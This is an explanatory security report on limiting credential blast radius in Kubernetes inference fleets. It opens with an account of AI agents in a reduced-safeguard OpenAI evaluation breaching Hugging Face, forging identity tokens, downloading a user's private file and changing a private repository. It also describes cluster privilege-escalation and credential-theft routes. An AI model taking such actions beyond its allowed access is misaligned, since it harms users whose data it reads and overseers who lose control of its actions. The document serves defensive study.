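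The agents also took a signing key, which Hugging Face's systems used to issue identity tokens. With it, they could make new tokens that the company's services accepted as genuine. Delinea, working from Hugging Face's timeline, says investigators saw the agents use these forged tokens only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI's later report, however, says an agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file may belong to one of the five datasets that Hugging Face counted, but it wasn't the agents' own data.

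The agents could write to source code as well as read it. OpenAI reports that they changed a private repository, opened a draft request to merge the change and triggered the repository's automated tests. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a release. Hugging Face also found no writes to the internal database from the affected nodes and no sign of bulk copying in its network records. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that some data could still have left without a bulk transfer, and that the agents had the power to alter the code even though their change never shipped.

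The agents' goal also helped keep the damage small. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A criminal with administrator rights over the same clusters could have deleted data, demanded a ransom or run other programs on the machines. The agents gained access to much more than they damaged, so their access is a better measure of the blast radius of a similar mistake.

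### Ordinary mistakes or machine speed

One explanation is that ordinary mistakes caused the intrusion. noze names three: the connector's unrestricted rights, a signing key that a compromised workload could read, and a private-network key that was equally exposed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, calls the path from worker to credentials to several clusters familiar. Hugging Face largely agrees. It acknowledged that a capable human attacker could have found the same flaws, according to techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*.

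The table supports this explanation. Apart from the flaws in the dataset worker's code, every link depended on a permission that was broader than necessary. Delinea concedes that the decisive steps didn't require the agents' speed.

But Hugging Face ended its timeline with a different emphasis: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." As with the recent attacks that the NCSC described, the weaknesses were old. On this view, the change is that AI agents can discover with much less effort which weaknesses can be combined. Delinea counts only 271 actions, about 1.5% of the total, in the phases when the attack moved through Hugging Face's internal systems. Most of the other actions did not advance the attack.

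A person working by trial and error, at one action a minute for eight hours a day, would need about 37 working days to perform all 17,613 actions. At the same pace, someone who already knew the route could perform the 271 actions in about four and a half hours. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a skilled intruder would skip many of the failed attempts and script others, and because the total includes work outside Hugging Face.

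Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a similar intrusion in which an attacker directed AI agents through a company's network without needing a previously unknown flaw. SC Media's *Human attacker uses AI agents to breach enterprise network* reports that the intrusion took under 10 hours, compared with an estimated two weeks for human operators.

The two explanations are mostly compatible. Excess permissions explain why a route existed, and machine speed helps explain why the agents found it in a weekend. Neither is a basis for estimating how often intrusions like this will happen. The Hugging Face case began with an unusual evaluation in which OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards.

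They differ more on what a defender should have done beforehand. When searching for a way through took a lot of time and effort, an operator could reasonably postpone fixing a weakness that was useful only in combination with several others. A storage driver with too many rights might have looked like a low priority if an intruder first needed code execution, access to the metadata service and the node's identity. That reasoning is much weaker if agents can test thousands of combinations over a weekend.

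Speed also makes a quick response more important, but the controls that held at Hugging Face suggest that permissions should come first, because a database that refuses connections from a worker node will refuse them however many times an attacker tries. Finding the combinations in advance is harder, because different teams may own the storage driver, the secrets and the connector, and each team may see only a small risk in its own part.

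## Mapping and measuring what one server can reach

The route through Hugging Face combined permissions that may each have looked harmless. An operator can search for such combinations in advance by drawing the fleet as a graph of points joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means an intruder who controls A can take control of B. A server's blast radius is everything an intruder can reach by following arrows from it.

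Security researchers call this an attack graph. MulVAL, an older tool, works out the arrows from logical rules. According to *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026), MulVAL's paths are accurate, but someone has to write the rules by hand for each environment. Newer tools have Kubernetes rules built in, but an operator still needs to know how the map works to notice what is missing from it.

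### Drawing the arrows

The operator starts by listing the servers, the identities (such as service accounts and cloud roles), the secrets and the shared services. Each entry becomes a point on the map. Listing every identity is hard because Kubernetes has no central directory of them, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Turning Kubernetes Last Access to Kubernetes Least Access Using KIEMPossible* (2025). The operator has to gather them from each cluster's control plane, the cloud account and any outside tool that can log in.

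Next, the operator draws an arrow from A to B if control of A gives a credential that B accepts and the network lets A connect to B. A stolen database password, for example, adds no arrow if the database refuses connections from that server. Some services accept messages without any credential, so a connection alone is enough to add an arrow. The four servers that share one copy of a large model accept messages this way, so the map needs arrows between all of them.

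Arrows point in the direction of control, which is sometimes opposite to the direction of the connection. For example, a server always opens the connection to the image registry when it downloads its software, but the arrow goes from the registry to the server because whoever controls the registry decides what the server runs. If the server can also write to the registry, a second arrow goes from the server to the registry.

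Within a cluster, many of the arrows come from permissions. *JANUS* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangerous ones into 13 families, which make a useful checklist. They include reading secrets, requesting tokens for service accounts, running commands in other pods, creating or changing workloads, and changing which roles an account holds. Some dangerous permissions sound harmless. Datadog's *The state of DevSecOps, more AI Risks, and Kubernetes vulnerabilities* gives the example of GET access to a node's proxy, which looks read-only but lets its holder run code in the containers on that node.

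Credential boundaries may not match network boundaries. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) keeps service calls and credential flows in separate graphs. Two clusters on separate networks may both accept tokens from one issuer, and an intruder who controls the issuer can make valid tokens for either. The map therefore needs a point for the issuer, with an arrow to every service that accepts its tokens and that the intruder could connect to.

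### Measuring reach and ranking the arrows

A search for what one server can reach starts with that server, adds every point its arrows lead to, then every point those lead to, and stops when a round adds nothing new. The server's reach is the number of servers found, including itself. A laptop can repeat this search for all 200 servers in the example fleet in less than a second.

Suppose that in the example fleet the four servers in each group in cluster A trust each other. Suppose also that someone has left a key for the deployment tool, which controls both clusters, in the settings of one of these servers, and that there are no other routes. That server and its three partners can reach all 200 servers. The other 96 servers in cluster A can reach four each, and the 100 servers in cluster B can reach only themselves. The mean reach is

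(4 × 200 + 96 × 4 + 100 × 1) / 200 ≈ 6.4

The operator ranks the arrows by removing one at a time and recomputing the mean. Removing the deployment key lowers the mean to 2.5. The groups contain 300 arrows between partners, and removing any one of them leaves the mean unchanged because an intruder can go through another partner.

Testing arrows one at a time can also miss a serious problem. If two routes lead to the same credential, closing only one leaves the reach unchanged, so both score zero. The shared connector in the July 2026 intrusion may have been such a case, with one route through the node and another through a pod's token. So the operator should also remove arrows in groups, such as all those that depend on one permission.

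Servers also differ in value. Taipale and Lainio weight each service by the damage its loss would cause. For each possible compromise, they add up the weights of everything it reaches and multiply the total by the chance of that compromise, then sum the results. Machines that intruders are likely to enter therefore count for more. The weights and chances are guesses, but even rough ones would rank a public gateway above an isolated test server.

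### A simple model of spread

A random model helps explain why a modest number of extra arrows can matter so much. Suppose that each server has c arrows to other servers on average, and that each arrow points to a server chosen at random. From one server, an intruder can reach about c others in one step, c² in two steps, c³ in three, and so on. If c is below 1, these numbers shrink, and the mean reach is

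1 + c + c² + c³ + … = 1 / (1 − c)

With c = 0.5, this gives 1 / 0.5 = 2 servers, the first one and one more.

If c is above 1, each step tends to reach more servers than the last, and the spread can take off. It slows only when most arrows lead to servers the intruder already has. Let N be the number of servers and s the share of them that the intruder ends up reaching. A server stays safe only if none of the sN reached servers has an arrow to it. Each of them has one with a chance of about c/N, so the chance that none does is (1 − c/N)^(sN), which is close to exp(−cs). The share of servers that stay safe is also 1 − s, so

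s = 1 − exp(−cs)

Repeated substitution solves this equation. With c = 2, a first guess of s = 1 gives 1 − exp(−2) ≈ 0.865. Putting 0.865 back into the right-hand side gives 0.823, the next substitution gives 0.807, and the values settle at about 0.797. In a fleet of 200, that is 0.797 × 200 ≈ 159 servers.

An intrusion doesn't always spread widely at c = 2. The first server may have no outgoing arrows, or may lead only to a few servers that have none. In this model the chance of wide spread equals s, so about one intrusion in five stops early.

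Going from c = 0.5 to c = 2 means four times as many arrows, but it raises the reach from about 2 servers to about 159 if the spread takes off. The threshold also means that a partial clean-up may achieve little. If the operator of a fleet with c = 2 removes a quarter of the arrows, c falls to 1.5 and an intruder can still reach about 117 servers. Removing somewhat more than half brings c below 1, where most intrusions stay small. (In a fleet of only 200 servers, both formulas are rough when c is very close to 1.)

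### Adding one shared credential

If 10 of the 200 servers share a credential that opens all 200, and c is still 0.5 for the ordinary arrows, an intruder reaches 2 servers on average through those arrows. Since 5% of servers hold the credential, the chance of reaching a holder is roughly 2 × 5% = 10%. The true figure is slightly lower because some intrusions reach more than one holder.

To get it, let g be the chance that an intrusion never reaches a holder. The first server must not be a holder, which has a chance of 0.95, and no server it leads to may lead to a holder either. In the random model this gives

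g = 0.95 × exp(−0.5 × (1 − g))

The solution is g ≈ 0.907, so the chance of reaching a holder is about 9%. Intrusions that miss every holder reach about 1.8 servers on average, a little less than before, because the larger ones are more likely to have met a holder. The mean reach is therefore

0.093 × 200 + 0.907 × 1.8 ≈ 20

One credential stored on 5% of the servers raises the mean number of servers an intrusion reaches from 2 to 20. About nine in ten intrusions stop after a handful of servers and the rest reach all 200, so hardly any would reach a number close to the mean.

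The same calculation shows which repair helps most.

| Change to the fleet | Chance of reaching a holder | Mean reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (c = 0.5, 10 holders) | 9% | 20 |
| Halve the ordinary arrows | 7% | 14 |
| Remove every ordinary arrow | 5% | 11 |
| Cut the holders from 10 to 2 | 2% | 6 |
| Remove the shared credential | 0% | 2 |

Removing the credential from eight of the ten servers that hold it limits an intruder more than removing every ordinary connection between servers in the fleet. Even with no connections to follow, an intruder has a one in 20 chance of starting on one of those ten.

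### Where the model fails

Real clusters are not random, so the average number of arrows can be badly misleading. Counting the shared credential, the fleet above has (190 × 0.5 + 10 × 199) / 200 ≈ 10.4 arrows per server. With c = 10.4, the formula for s predicts that nearly every intrusion takes nearly the whole fleet. The correct figure is 9% of intrusions, because almost all the arrows start from ten servers.

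Grouping also causes a large error. In cluster A, each server has three arrows, one to each of its partners. With c = 3, the model predicts that a spread that takes off reaches 94 of the 100 servers. If there are no other arrows, it actually reaches only the four servers in the group.

Arrows are also correlated. An operator builds many servers from one template, so a carelessly granted permission tends to appear on all of them or none. A flaw in shared software has an even larger effect. If all 200 servers run an engine with the same exploitable flaw and can connect to each other, each server gains 199 arrows without anyone changing a setting.

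A flaw in one central tool can be just as bad. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Argo CD Repo-Server Flaw Could Let Attackers Take Over Kubernetes Clusters* (July 2026) described a flaw in Argo CD, a widely used deployment tool, that had no fix at the time. Anyone who could reach one of the tool's internal ports could run code in it without logging in, and the researchers who found the flaw said this could lead to control of the whole cluster. On the map, the flaw adds an arrow to Argo CD from every pod that can reach that port.

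The model helps build intuition about thresholds and shared credentials. To decide what to fix, an operator should compute the server's reach from the actual map, then again assuming the engine has an undiscovered flaw.

### Clusters taken over through add-ons

When a server in a real cluster holds a powerful credential, the reason is often an add-on, a program that provides a service such as storage, networking or monitoring. Many add-ons run a pod on every node, which puts their credentials on every node too. In 2022, Palo Alto Networks' *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation* reported that 62.5% of the Kubernetes platforms it reviewed distributed privileged credentials this way. In half of the platforms, escaping from a single container was enough to take over the cluster. A talk at the Black Hat security conference that year used the name "trampolines" for pods whose permissions let an intruder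 bounce around a cluster.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Take Over the Whole Cluster*, examined all 153 projects then listed by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes and related open-source software. They looked for unnecessary add-on permissions that would help an intruder who already controlled one node, and found potential risks in 51 projects, or a third.

KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines in a cluster, shows how two such permissions combine. One of its components ran on every node and could modify any other node. Another ran on a single node and could read every secret in the cluster. An intruder with the first component's token could mark all the other nodes as unusable, so that Kubernetes moved the second component onto the intruder's node. The intruder could then take that component's token and read the secrets, which might include an administrator's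 token that could give control of the cluster. In two other add-ons, CubeFS and OpenKruise, the component on every node could read all the secrets itself, so an intruder on any node could have read them without first moving another component there.

Yang, Shen and colleagues found the same weakness in the managed Kubernetes services of the four largest cloud providers. Some of the add-ons that each service could install at startup had risky permissions: 3 of 14 at Google, 3 of 13 at Amazon, 2 of 7 at Microsoft and 9 of 13 at Alibaba. All four companies confirmed the findings. Separately, Unit 42 found that an intruder who could run code in the logging add-on of a Google cluster could take over the whole cluster if it also had Google's service mesh, which manages traffic between services. Google fixed the logging and service mesh settings in December 2023.

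The 2023 study starts from a captured node, which an intruder usually gets only by escaping from a container. *EPScan* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts from one compromised pod instead. Its tool analyses each program in a pod to work out which permissions the program needs, then compares these with the permissions it requests. Among 108 applications, the tool found exploitable excess permissions in 106 pods, which belonged to 50 of the applications. Its precision was 94.6%, so about one report in 20 was wrong.

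That is 46% of applications, against 33% two years earlier, but the increase doesn't show that add-ons got worse, because Gu and colleagues used a different sample and also counted harm to other pods, which is less serious than control of the cluster. Both studies measured what an intruder could do in principle. They cover general-purpose add-ons, but the same checks make sense for the GPU tools and storage drivers in an inference fleet.

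Intruders used such a route in a mid-2025 attack on a cryptocurrency exchange, which Unit 42 investigated and linked to a North Korean group. They took over a developer's workstation and used the developer's cloud session to start a pod in the production cluster. The pod exposed the token of a management account used for automated deployment. The intruders used this token to read secrets, work across the cluster and move into the exchange's cloud systems, where they stole millions in cryptocurrency. Unit 42 also saw suspicious activity that might be token theft in 22% of cloud environments in 2025, though confirmed thefts would be fewer.

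### Arrows that a list of permissions leaves out

Some arrows exist even when every permission is necessary. Many clusters run management programs, which Kubernetes calls operators, that carry out users' requests, such as creating a database. A user may be allowed to file requests in only one namespace (a named division of the cluster), while the program has permissions in all of them. If a request can name a secret in another namespace and the program doesn't check whether the user may read it, the program will fetch it for the user. This creates an arrow from anyone who can file a request to everything the program can read.

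In *Breaking the Bulkhead*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) scanned 2,268 of these programs and judged over 14% potentially vulnerable. Developers had confirmed seven of the flaws when the paper came out, so the share an intruder could exploit is uncertain.

Network connections are also easy to miss. By default, every pod in a cluster can connect to every other pod. In *Inside Job* (2025), Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues installed 287 open-source applications from six organisations and compared the ports each one declared with the ports it opened. With this and other checks, they found 634 network misconfigurations, most of which existing tools couldn't detect.

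One of the applications was Concourse, which builds and tests software. Its main server opened undeclared ports that controlled its workers, and any pod in the cluster could connect to these ports. Bufalino and colleagues used them to start their own containers and edit running jobs. A map drawn from the application's configuration files would not have shown these connections. An operator can find undeclared ports by checking which ports each running container listens on.

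### Tools for drawing the map

*KubeHound* (Fox, Terriac and Schweisguth, 2023) introduced an open-source tool of the same name from Datadog, a monitoring company. The tool reads a cluster's objects from the control plane and connects them using built-in attack types. Datadog lists more than 25 of these. In a fictional cluster of 1,982 containers, the tool found 66,984 paths to full control. Most were near-duplicates, because one service often runs as many identical containers. Counting each container name once reduced the total to 771. Only about 20 paths began at a service exposed outside the cluster.

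Fox and colleagues then measured the effect of stopping intruders from guessing the names of secrets. This fix removed 16 of the 18 paths from exposed services that they counted at that point. The two remaining paths still led to full control, and an intruder needs only one. Counting paths is a good way to find common weaknesses, but what an intruder can still reach is a better measure of whether a fix has contained them.

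The map can also save time during an incident. For one compromised container in the demonstration, it cut the number of containers to investigate from 300 to 14.

Gupta's *IceKube* describes a similar tool from the security company WithSecure, with 25 attack techniques. IceKube stores the facts about a cluster separately from the attack arrows, so an analyst can add or delete arrows without altering the facts. WithSecure's consultants needed to do this when they found that, in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, anyone who could edit a particular settings object could become a full administrator. IceKube had no arrow for this, so they added one. The tool sensibly leaves out the contents of secrets, but as a result it can't show what a stored key gives access to.

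IBM's *Bloodhound-Kube* exports its map to BloodHound, a program that many security teams already use for Windows networks. IBM notes that the map includes only what the tool's login has permission to read. A restricted login can therefore make a cluster look safer than it is, while a login with permission to read everything is a powerful credential that should also be on the map.

| Tool | Where its arrows come from | What it misses |
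| --- | --- | --- |
| KubeHound | Objects and permissions in a cluster | At launch, critical paths to anything other than full control of the cluster, such as model weights |
| IceKube | Objects and permissions in a cluster, plus arrows the analyst adds | What the keys inside secrets open |
| Bloodhound-Kube | Objects and permissions in a cluster | Detailed network reachability, service-mesh policies and cloud permissions |
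| IAMGraph | Trust between identities in Amazon cloud accounts | Routes inside a cluster |
| KuTIE | Live traffic between services | Connections that no service has used yet |

WithSecure's *IAMGraph* describes a tool of the same name that covers the cloud accounts that maps of a single cluster tend to leave out. KuTIE, the research tool in *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?*, shows which services exchange traffic, which helps an operator decide which connections can be closed without breaking anything. But an intruder can use a connection that no service has ever used, so the map still needs to show unused connections. An intruder can also use permissions that no one has used before, and Li and colleagues point out that a list of what an account may do doesn't show whether anyone has done it.

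No single tool covers everything. Trecek (2026), who tested scanners on ten deliberately vulnerable configurations, recommends using several and checking both the configuration files and the running cluster. The operator must then combine the results and add what none of the tools can detect. In the example fleet, these additions would include the trust between the four servers that share a model, the server that can write to the registry, and the queue that feeds both clusters.

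## Replacing shared and long-lived credentials

Many of the paths an intruder can take through a fleet depend on credentials, and an operator can often remove one of these paths by changing a setting or deleting a file. Credentials are also easy to copy, and an intruder can use a stolen key from any machine that can reach the service it opens, even after the operator has shut down the server it came from.

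### What an inference server holds

The table lists what an intruder might find after taking over one inference server. Few servers hold all of these.

| Credential | Where an intruder finds it | What it can open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service account token | A file in the pod | The cluster's control plane, as far as the account's role allows |
| The node's cloud role | The metadata service | Parts of the cloud account and, on Amazon's managed Kubernetes, the control plane |
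| Registry or build-system key | The pod's settings or a mounted secret | The images that other servers run, if the key can write |
| Model-store key | The pod's settings or a mounted secret | Private weights, and the files that other servers load if the key can write |
| Queue or database password | The pod's settings | Other users' requests |
| SSH key, for logging in to other machines | A file on the node | Every machine that accepts the key |
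| Scheduler key | A file on every machine in the cluster | Jobs in any user's name |

Several of these keys are often stored in environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. Delinea notes that environment variables have no access control, expiry date or record of who read them. A flaw that lets an outsider read files on a server therefore exposes at least every credential in those variables, as the first dataset flaw did at Hugging Face. An operator can count those credentials in advance, but Delinea suspects that hardly anyone has.

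Research clusters often use the same key on every machine. Slurm usually uses a program called MUNGE to prove which user sent a request, and MUNGE needs the same secret key on every machine in the cluster. Someone with root on one machine can read that key and send requests in any user's name. The operator can't give each machine its own key, but can use a different one for each cluster and keep inference containers from getting root.

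SSH does not require machines to share a key, but teams copy one to every machine so their scripts can log in anywhere without a password. In the example fleet, that would let an intruder with root on one server log in to the other 199. The usual replacement is a certificate that a central service issues to a named person or machine and that expires after a few hours.

### The metadata service in 2024 and 2026

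A pod that can contact the metadata service can usually get credentials meant for its node. In 2024 the cloud-security company Wiz used this weakness in a test of Hugging Face's Inference API, which lets people try models on the site without installing them. The researchers copied a small public model, changed its pickle file to run their code, uploaded it as a private model and requested a prediction. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled the ones it considered dangerous, but still ran them because many of its users depended on the format.

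The code ran in a pod on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. The researchers got the node's cloud credentials and exchanged them for a token that the control plane accepted as the node's own. The exchange required the cluster's exact name, which they found in a label on the account's machines. The node's role had permission to list those machines by default. With the token, the researchers could list all the pods in the cluster and read the secrets belonging to their own pod.

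Wiz's two accounts differ on whether the researchers then reached other customers' models and datasets. A short entry in Wiz's incident database says they did. The full write-up is more detailed and describes no such access. It says the secrets proved that lateral movement was possible and could have done serious damage in the wrong hands. The cautious reading is that the researchers found a route to other customers' data but did not use it.

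The same project also tested the service that builds customers' applications. The build environment could read and overwrite every image in an internal registry that many customers shared. An intruder in that environment could have altered other customers' software without stealing another credential. Wiz recommended that operators require authentication even for internal registries.

For the metadata problem, Wiz recommended using the second version of Amazon's metadata service with a hop limit. In this version, a program must get a session token before it can request anything else. The hop limit sets how many network steps the reply carrying that token can travel. An ordinary pod has its own network address, which puts it one step further away than the node, so with a limit of one, the reply reaches programs on the node but not those in the pod.

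Requiring the session token usually stops an intruder who can only make the server fetch a web address, since that rarely allows the two-part exchange. An intruder who runs code in the pod can request the token, so the hop limit is also needed to stop them.

Wiz described the open metadata service as a common misconfiguration or insecure default. Its researchers had seen it so often that they had already included it in a public training exercise. In July 2026 the same step worked again at Hugging Face, this time from a dataset worker. According to noze, the company blocked pods from the metadata service across the cluster only after that intrusion.

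It isn't clear why the route was still open, and noze gives no reason. Wiz says it worked with Hugging Face to mitigate the 2024 problem, and that Hugging Face then adopted its scanning software. The earlier test concerned the inference service, so the fix may have covered only the machines that ran it, though that is a guess. This would be an easy mistake, because each new group of nodes starts with the provider's default unless someone has changed the template. An operator who closes this route should therefore check every group of nodes, including those that handle uploads, builds and other supporting work.

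### Three sets of credentials in one pod

Microsoft Azure also has a metadata service, and a pod may have good reasons to use it. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs an attack from the activity records of Azure's managed Kubernetes service. Identity credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package landed in an inference pod. The attacker didn't need a known software flaw or a container escape.

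Sharma and Sedai, who work on Microsoft's cloud-security product, describe three sets of credentials that one inference pod can expose even in a well-configured cluster. The service account token gives access to internal interfaces and other workloads. Build-pipeline credentials give access to registries, model stores and the systems that build software. The pod's managed identity, which Azure provides so that programs don't need stored keys, gives access to parts of the cloud account. An intruder would normally need several steps to collect all three sets, but can find them together in one pod.

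Nothing in the attack looked unusual. Inference pods often install packages as they start, so security teams learn to ignore installations. The attacker's request to the metadata service looked the same as the program's own. This is another reason to move pods to a different source of credentials. Once no pod has a legitimate reason to contact the metadata service, any pod's attempt to do so is worth an alarm.

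Sharma and Sedai also report that 51% of the workload identities they observed in production were completely inactive. They don't say how many identities, clusters or customers they looked at, over what period, or how long an identity had to go unused before they counted it as inactive. The period matters because an identity that runs one job a month would look inactive in most weeks. The 51% figure is a good reason for operators to count their own unused identities, but it's a poor estimate of what they will find. Sharma and Sedai also don't say whether 86 seconds was typical or unusually fast.

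The speed is plausible because a script needs only a few requests to read a token and get credentials from the metadata service. Criminals already have software that does this on every machine it enters.

### A worm that collects credentials

On April 28, 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne found a script that deleted the tools of a rival criminal group, TeamPCP, from infected machines and then installed its own. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes the software as a worm (a program that spreads by itself) built to steal credentials from cloud systems. TeamPCP had broken into a popular security scanner in February, which led to the attack on the LiteLLM gateway library in March.

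On each machine, the worm gathers nearly everything in the table above. It takes environment variables, configuration files, SSH keys, service account tokens and the machine's cloud credentials, and searches the history of code repositories for deleted keys. It also reads lists of machines that users have connected to before, to find where the SSH keys might work.

It then uses a service account token it found to list the pods in the cluster and try to run its collection program in each one. It also requests stored secrets directly from the control plane. SentinelLABS notes that this can succeed even where the token's role forbids running commands in pods, because Kubernetes treats the two as separate permissions. Removing only the permission to run commands therefore leaves the secrets exposed.

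The worm tries to log in to other machines with the SSH keys and installs itself wherever one works. It also looks for Ray clusters and submits itself to them as a job. A second set of tools on the same criminal server searched for keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and two widely used password stores.

Most criminal software of this kind also mines cryptocurrency on the machines it infects. PCPJack doesn't, and it removes TeamPCP's miners. SentinelLABS concludes that PCPJack's owner planned to make money from the stolen credentials through fraud, spam, extortion or resale. Shutting down an infected machine ends the theft of its GPU time, but a stolen key may still work afterwards.

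SentinelLABS mainly analyzed the worm's code, which is good evidence of what the worm was built to do but not of how many clusters it entered. When the researchers tested the account meant to receive the stolen data, the messaging service rejected its login, so some of the thefts may have failed. Disabling the older version of Amazon's metadata service would also have stopped part of the collection, because the worm's request works only with that version. A small change to the worm would get around this, and the cluster operator would then need the hop limit.

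PCPJack is one of several such programs. Unit 42 describes TeamPCP's own worm, which checks whether it is in a Kubernetes cluster and, if so, downloads a separate program to collect the cluster's credentials. Another malware framework, VoidLink, has a component that targets the folder where pods keep their tokens. Unit 42 also reports that hostile activity involving Kubernetes, including token theft, rose 282% in a year. Some of that rise could come from better detection or more customers, but the tools show that attackers now expect to find tokens in pods.

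### How long a stolen token lasts

A credential that expires is worth less to a thief. Suppose a token is valid for a time L and an intruder steals it at a random moment. The time left is equally likely to be anything between zero and L, so the average is L/2. That is 12 hours for a 24-hour token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. The chance that the token still works at a time t after the theft is

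1 − t/L

as long as t is less than L, and zero after that. The table applies this to two delays. In Microsoft's case, 86 seconds was enough to get credentials out of the cluster. Ten hours is roughly what the agents at Hugging Face took to get from the pod's token to control of the node.

| Lifetime | Average time left when stolen | Still works after 86 seconds | Still works after 10 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
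| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 90% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 98% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 99.9% | 58% |
| 90 days | 45 days | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| No expiry | Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Short lifetimes are very effective against slow uses of a stolen credential. A one-hour token will have expired by the time someone buys it the next day or finds it in an old log file. But even a 15-minute lifetime fails nine times in ten against a script that uses the token immediately.

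Real tokens can last longer than this calculation suggests. Kubernetes normally replaces a pod's token after 80% of its lifetime, so a one-hour token in the pod's file always has at least 12 minutes left, and 36 minutes on average. An intruder who can request new tokens gets the whole lifetime. At Hugging Face, the agents asked the control plane for the storage driver's tokens and received ones valid for the full 24 hours. By default, Kubernetes can also extend the tokens it automatically puts in pods to as much as a year, so that older programs don't break. Operators should check the expiry date inside a real token instead of relying on the documentation.

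The bigger limit is that short lifetimes don't help until the operator removes the intruder from the server. The server has to get a new token before the old one expires, and the intruder can read the new one from the same file. The intruder's access therefore lasts as long as they hold the server, plus the time left on the last token they took. If they hold it for three days, their access lasts at most 73 hours with one-hour tokens and 96 hours with 24-hour tokens. With a key that never expires, it lasts until someone replaces the key.

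Attackers can also do enormous damage with temporary credentials before they expire. Unit 42 reports that in February 2025, North Korean hackers stole temporary AWS session tokens from a developer at a software supplier to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. They used the tokens to get administrative access and stole about $1.5 billion.

An operator can also limit where a credential can be used. Delinea notes that the agents at Hugging Face used the node's credentials from two outside hosting providers, and that nothing checked where the requests came from. A rule that accepts those credentials only from the operator's own network would have blocked these requests, but not requests the agents sent through the compromised pod. Locking a key to the machine's security chip is stronger because software can't copy the key, but it can be hard to deploy. Tailscale had to turn this feature off by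 default on Linux and Windows after it caused problems with some customers' hardware.

### Blocking the metadata service

The controls below are in a sensible working order. Blocking pods from the metadata service comes first because it does the most for the least effort. It is a configuration change that removes a route from every pod to its node's identity.

Blocking the metadata service can break add-ons that depend on it. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, from a personal blog whose posts AI models draft and a person reviews, lists examples on Amazon's cloud. The driver that attaches disks can get most of what it needs from the Kubernetes control plane, but its feature for updating how many disks a node can hold works only with the metadata service. An operator should list which add-ons depend on the service and try the block on a test cluster first.

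The hop limit also doesn't affect pods that use their node's network directly, because they are no further from the metadata service than the node is. Kubernetes network rules generally don't cover these pods either. This is especially important for inference fleets, where pods that exchange data between GPU servers sometimes run this way for speed. The operator should limit the role of those nodes to what they need to join the cluster and start pods, because any other permission on the role, such as access to the model store, would be available to every such pod.

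If the block on the metadata service is too broad, disks fail to attach and programs report missing credentials, usually soon after the change. A block that is too narrow causes no errors, so nobody notices it. The operator can detect it by running a harmless test program in an ordinary pod on each group of nodes and checking whether the program gets a response from the metadata service.

### One identity for each service

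Pods that used the node's credentials for legitimate work, such as downloading weights, need a replacement. Workload identity gives each service its own temporary credentials, so no one has to store a cloud key in the pod. The cluster issues the pod a short-lived token that names its service account. The pod presents the token to the cloud provider, which checks the cluster's signature and returns temporary credentials for the one role the operator has assigned to that account.

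In the example fleet, the 25 copies of the large model in cluster A do the same work and can share one identity, so the fleet wouldn't need 200. The gateway, the monitoring system and the software that publishes new weights should each have their own. Separate identities also help investigators because, as Delinea points out, nobody can tell from the logs which system used a shared credential.

The main drawback is the work of finding every place that uses an old key, creating a role for each service and testing it. Tailscale explains why long-lived keys are still standard: "When security requires work, people don't do it." Hugging Face was partway through this change when the agents arrived, and extended workload identity to its remaining workloads afterwards.

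Some outside services accept only a fixed key, and Tailscale describes two ways to keep such a key off the server. A password vault can hold the key and give out short-lived credentials based on it, though Tailscale acknowledges that this takes a lot of effort to set up and maintain. Alternatively, a proxy can add the key to each request, so that the key is never on the server. An intruder on the server can still send requests through the proxy but can't copy the key from the server. Because the proxy holds many keys, it becomes an obvious target. Tailscale and Delinea both sell products of this kind, which is a reason to trust their recommendations somewhat less.

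Migrations most often fail because the old key stays in place. The service works with its new identity, everyone considers the job finished, and an intruder can still find the old key in the pod's settings a year later. Some programs also silently go back to an old key when the new identity fails. The operator can check for this by looking for any use of the old key after the migration date. If the key goes unused for a few weeks, the operator can disable it, wait to see whether anything breaks, and then delete it.

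Each token should also specify the service it is for, which Kubernetes calls the audience. The control plane will reject a token whose audience is the model store. As trackr.live explains, this protects against the reuse of a stolen token but not against an intruder who can request new ones, since the intruder can choose a different audience. By default, Kubernetes 1.33 lets a node request tokens only for audiences that its own pods already use. That would probably not have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, because nearly every pod has a token for the control plane.

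### Smaller permissions

Giving a server its own identity limits an intruder only if that identity has few permissions. At Hugging Face, limited permissions kept the agents from changing anything in the company's cloud account. An inference server typically needs to read one model, take requests from one queue and send measurements to the monitoring system. It doesn't need to write to the model store, read other services' secrets or create pods. Many inference engines never contact the Kubernetes control plane, so the operator can tell Kubernetes not to put a service account token in their pods. PCPJack's Kubernetes functions would then have no token to use there.

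The permission to list secrets needs particular care because Kubernetes returns their contents along with their names. An operator checking who has read a particular secret therefore has to look for list requests as well as direct reads.

Narrow permissions cause delays when a service has to perform a rare task. A server that loads new weights every three months may run without problems until the next update and then fail. An engineer under pressure may fix it by granting access to everything. Signs of a badly scoped role therefore include refused requests from a legitimate service and wildcards (entries that allow every action or every object). An operator can reduce the problem by testing the new role on rare tasks, such as a model update or a move to a backup cluster, before relying on it.

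### Separate administrators for each cluster

A tool that manages several clusters should have a different credential for each one, unlike the connector at Hugging Face. With separate credentials in the example fleet, an intruder who gets the one for cluster A would still have no control over cluster B.

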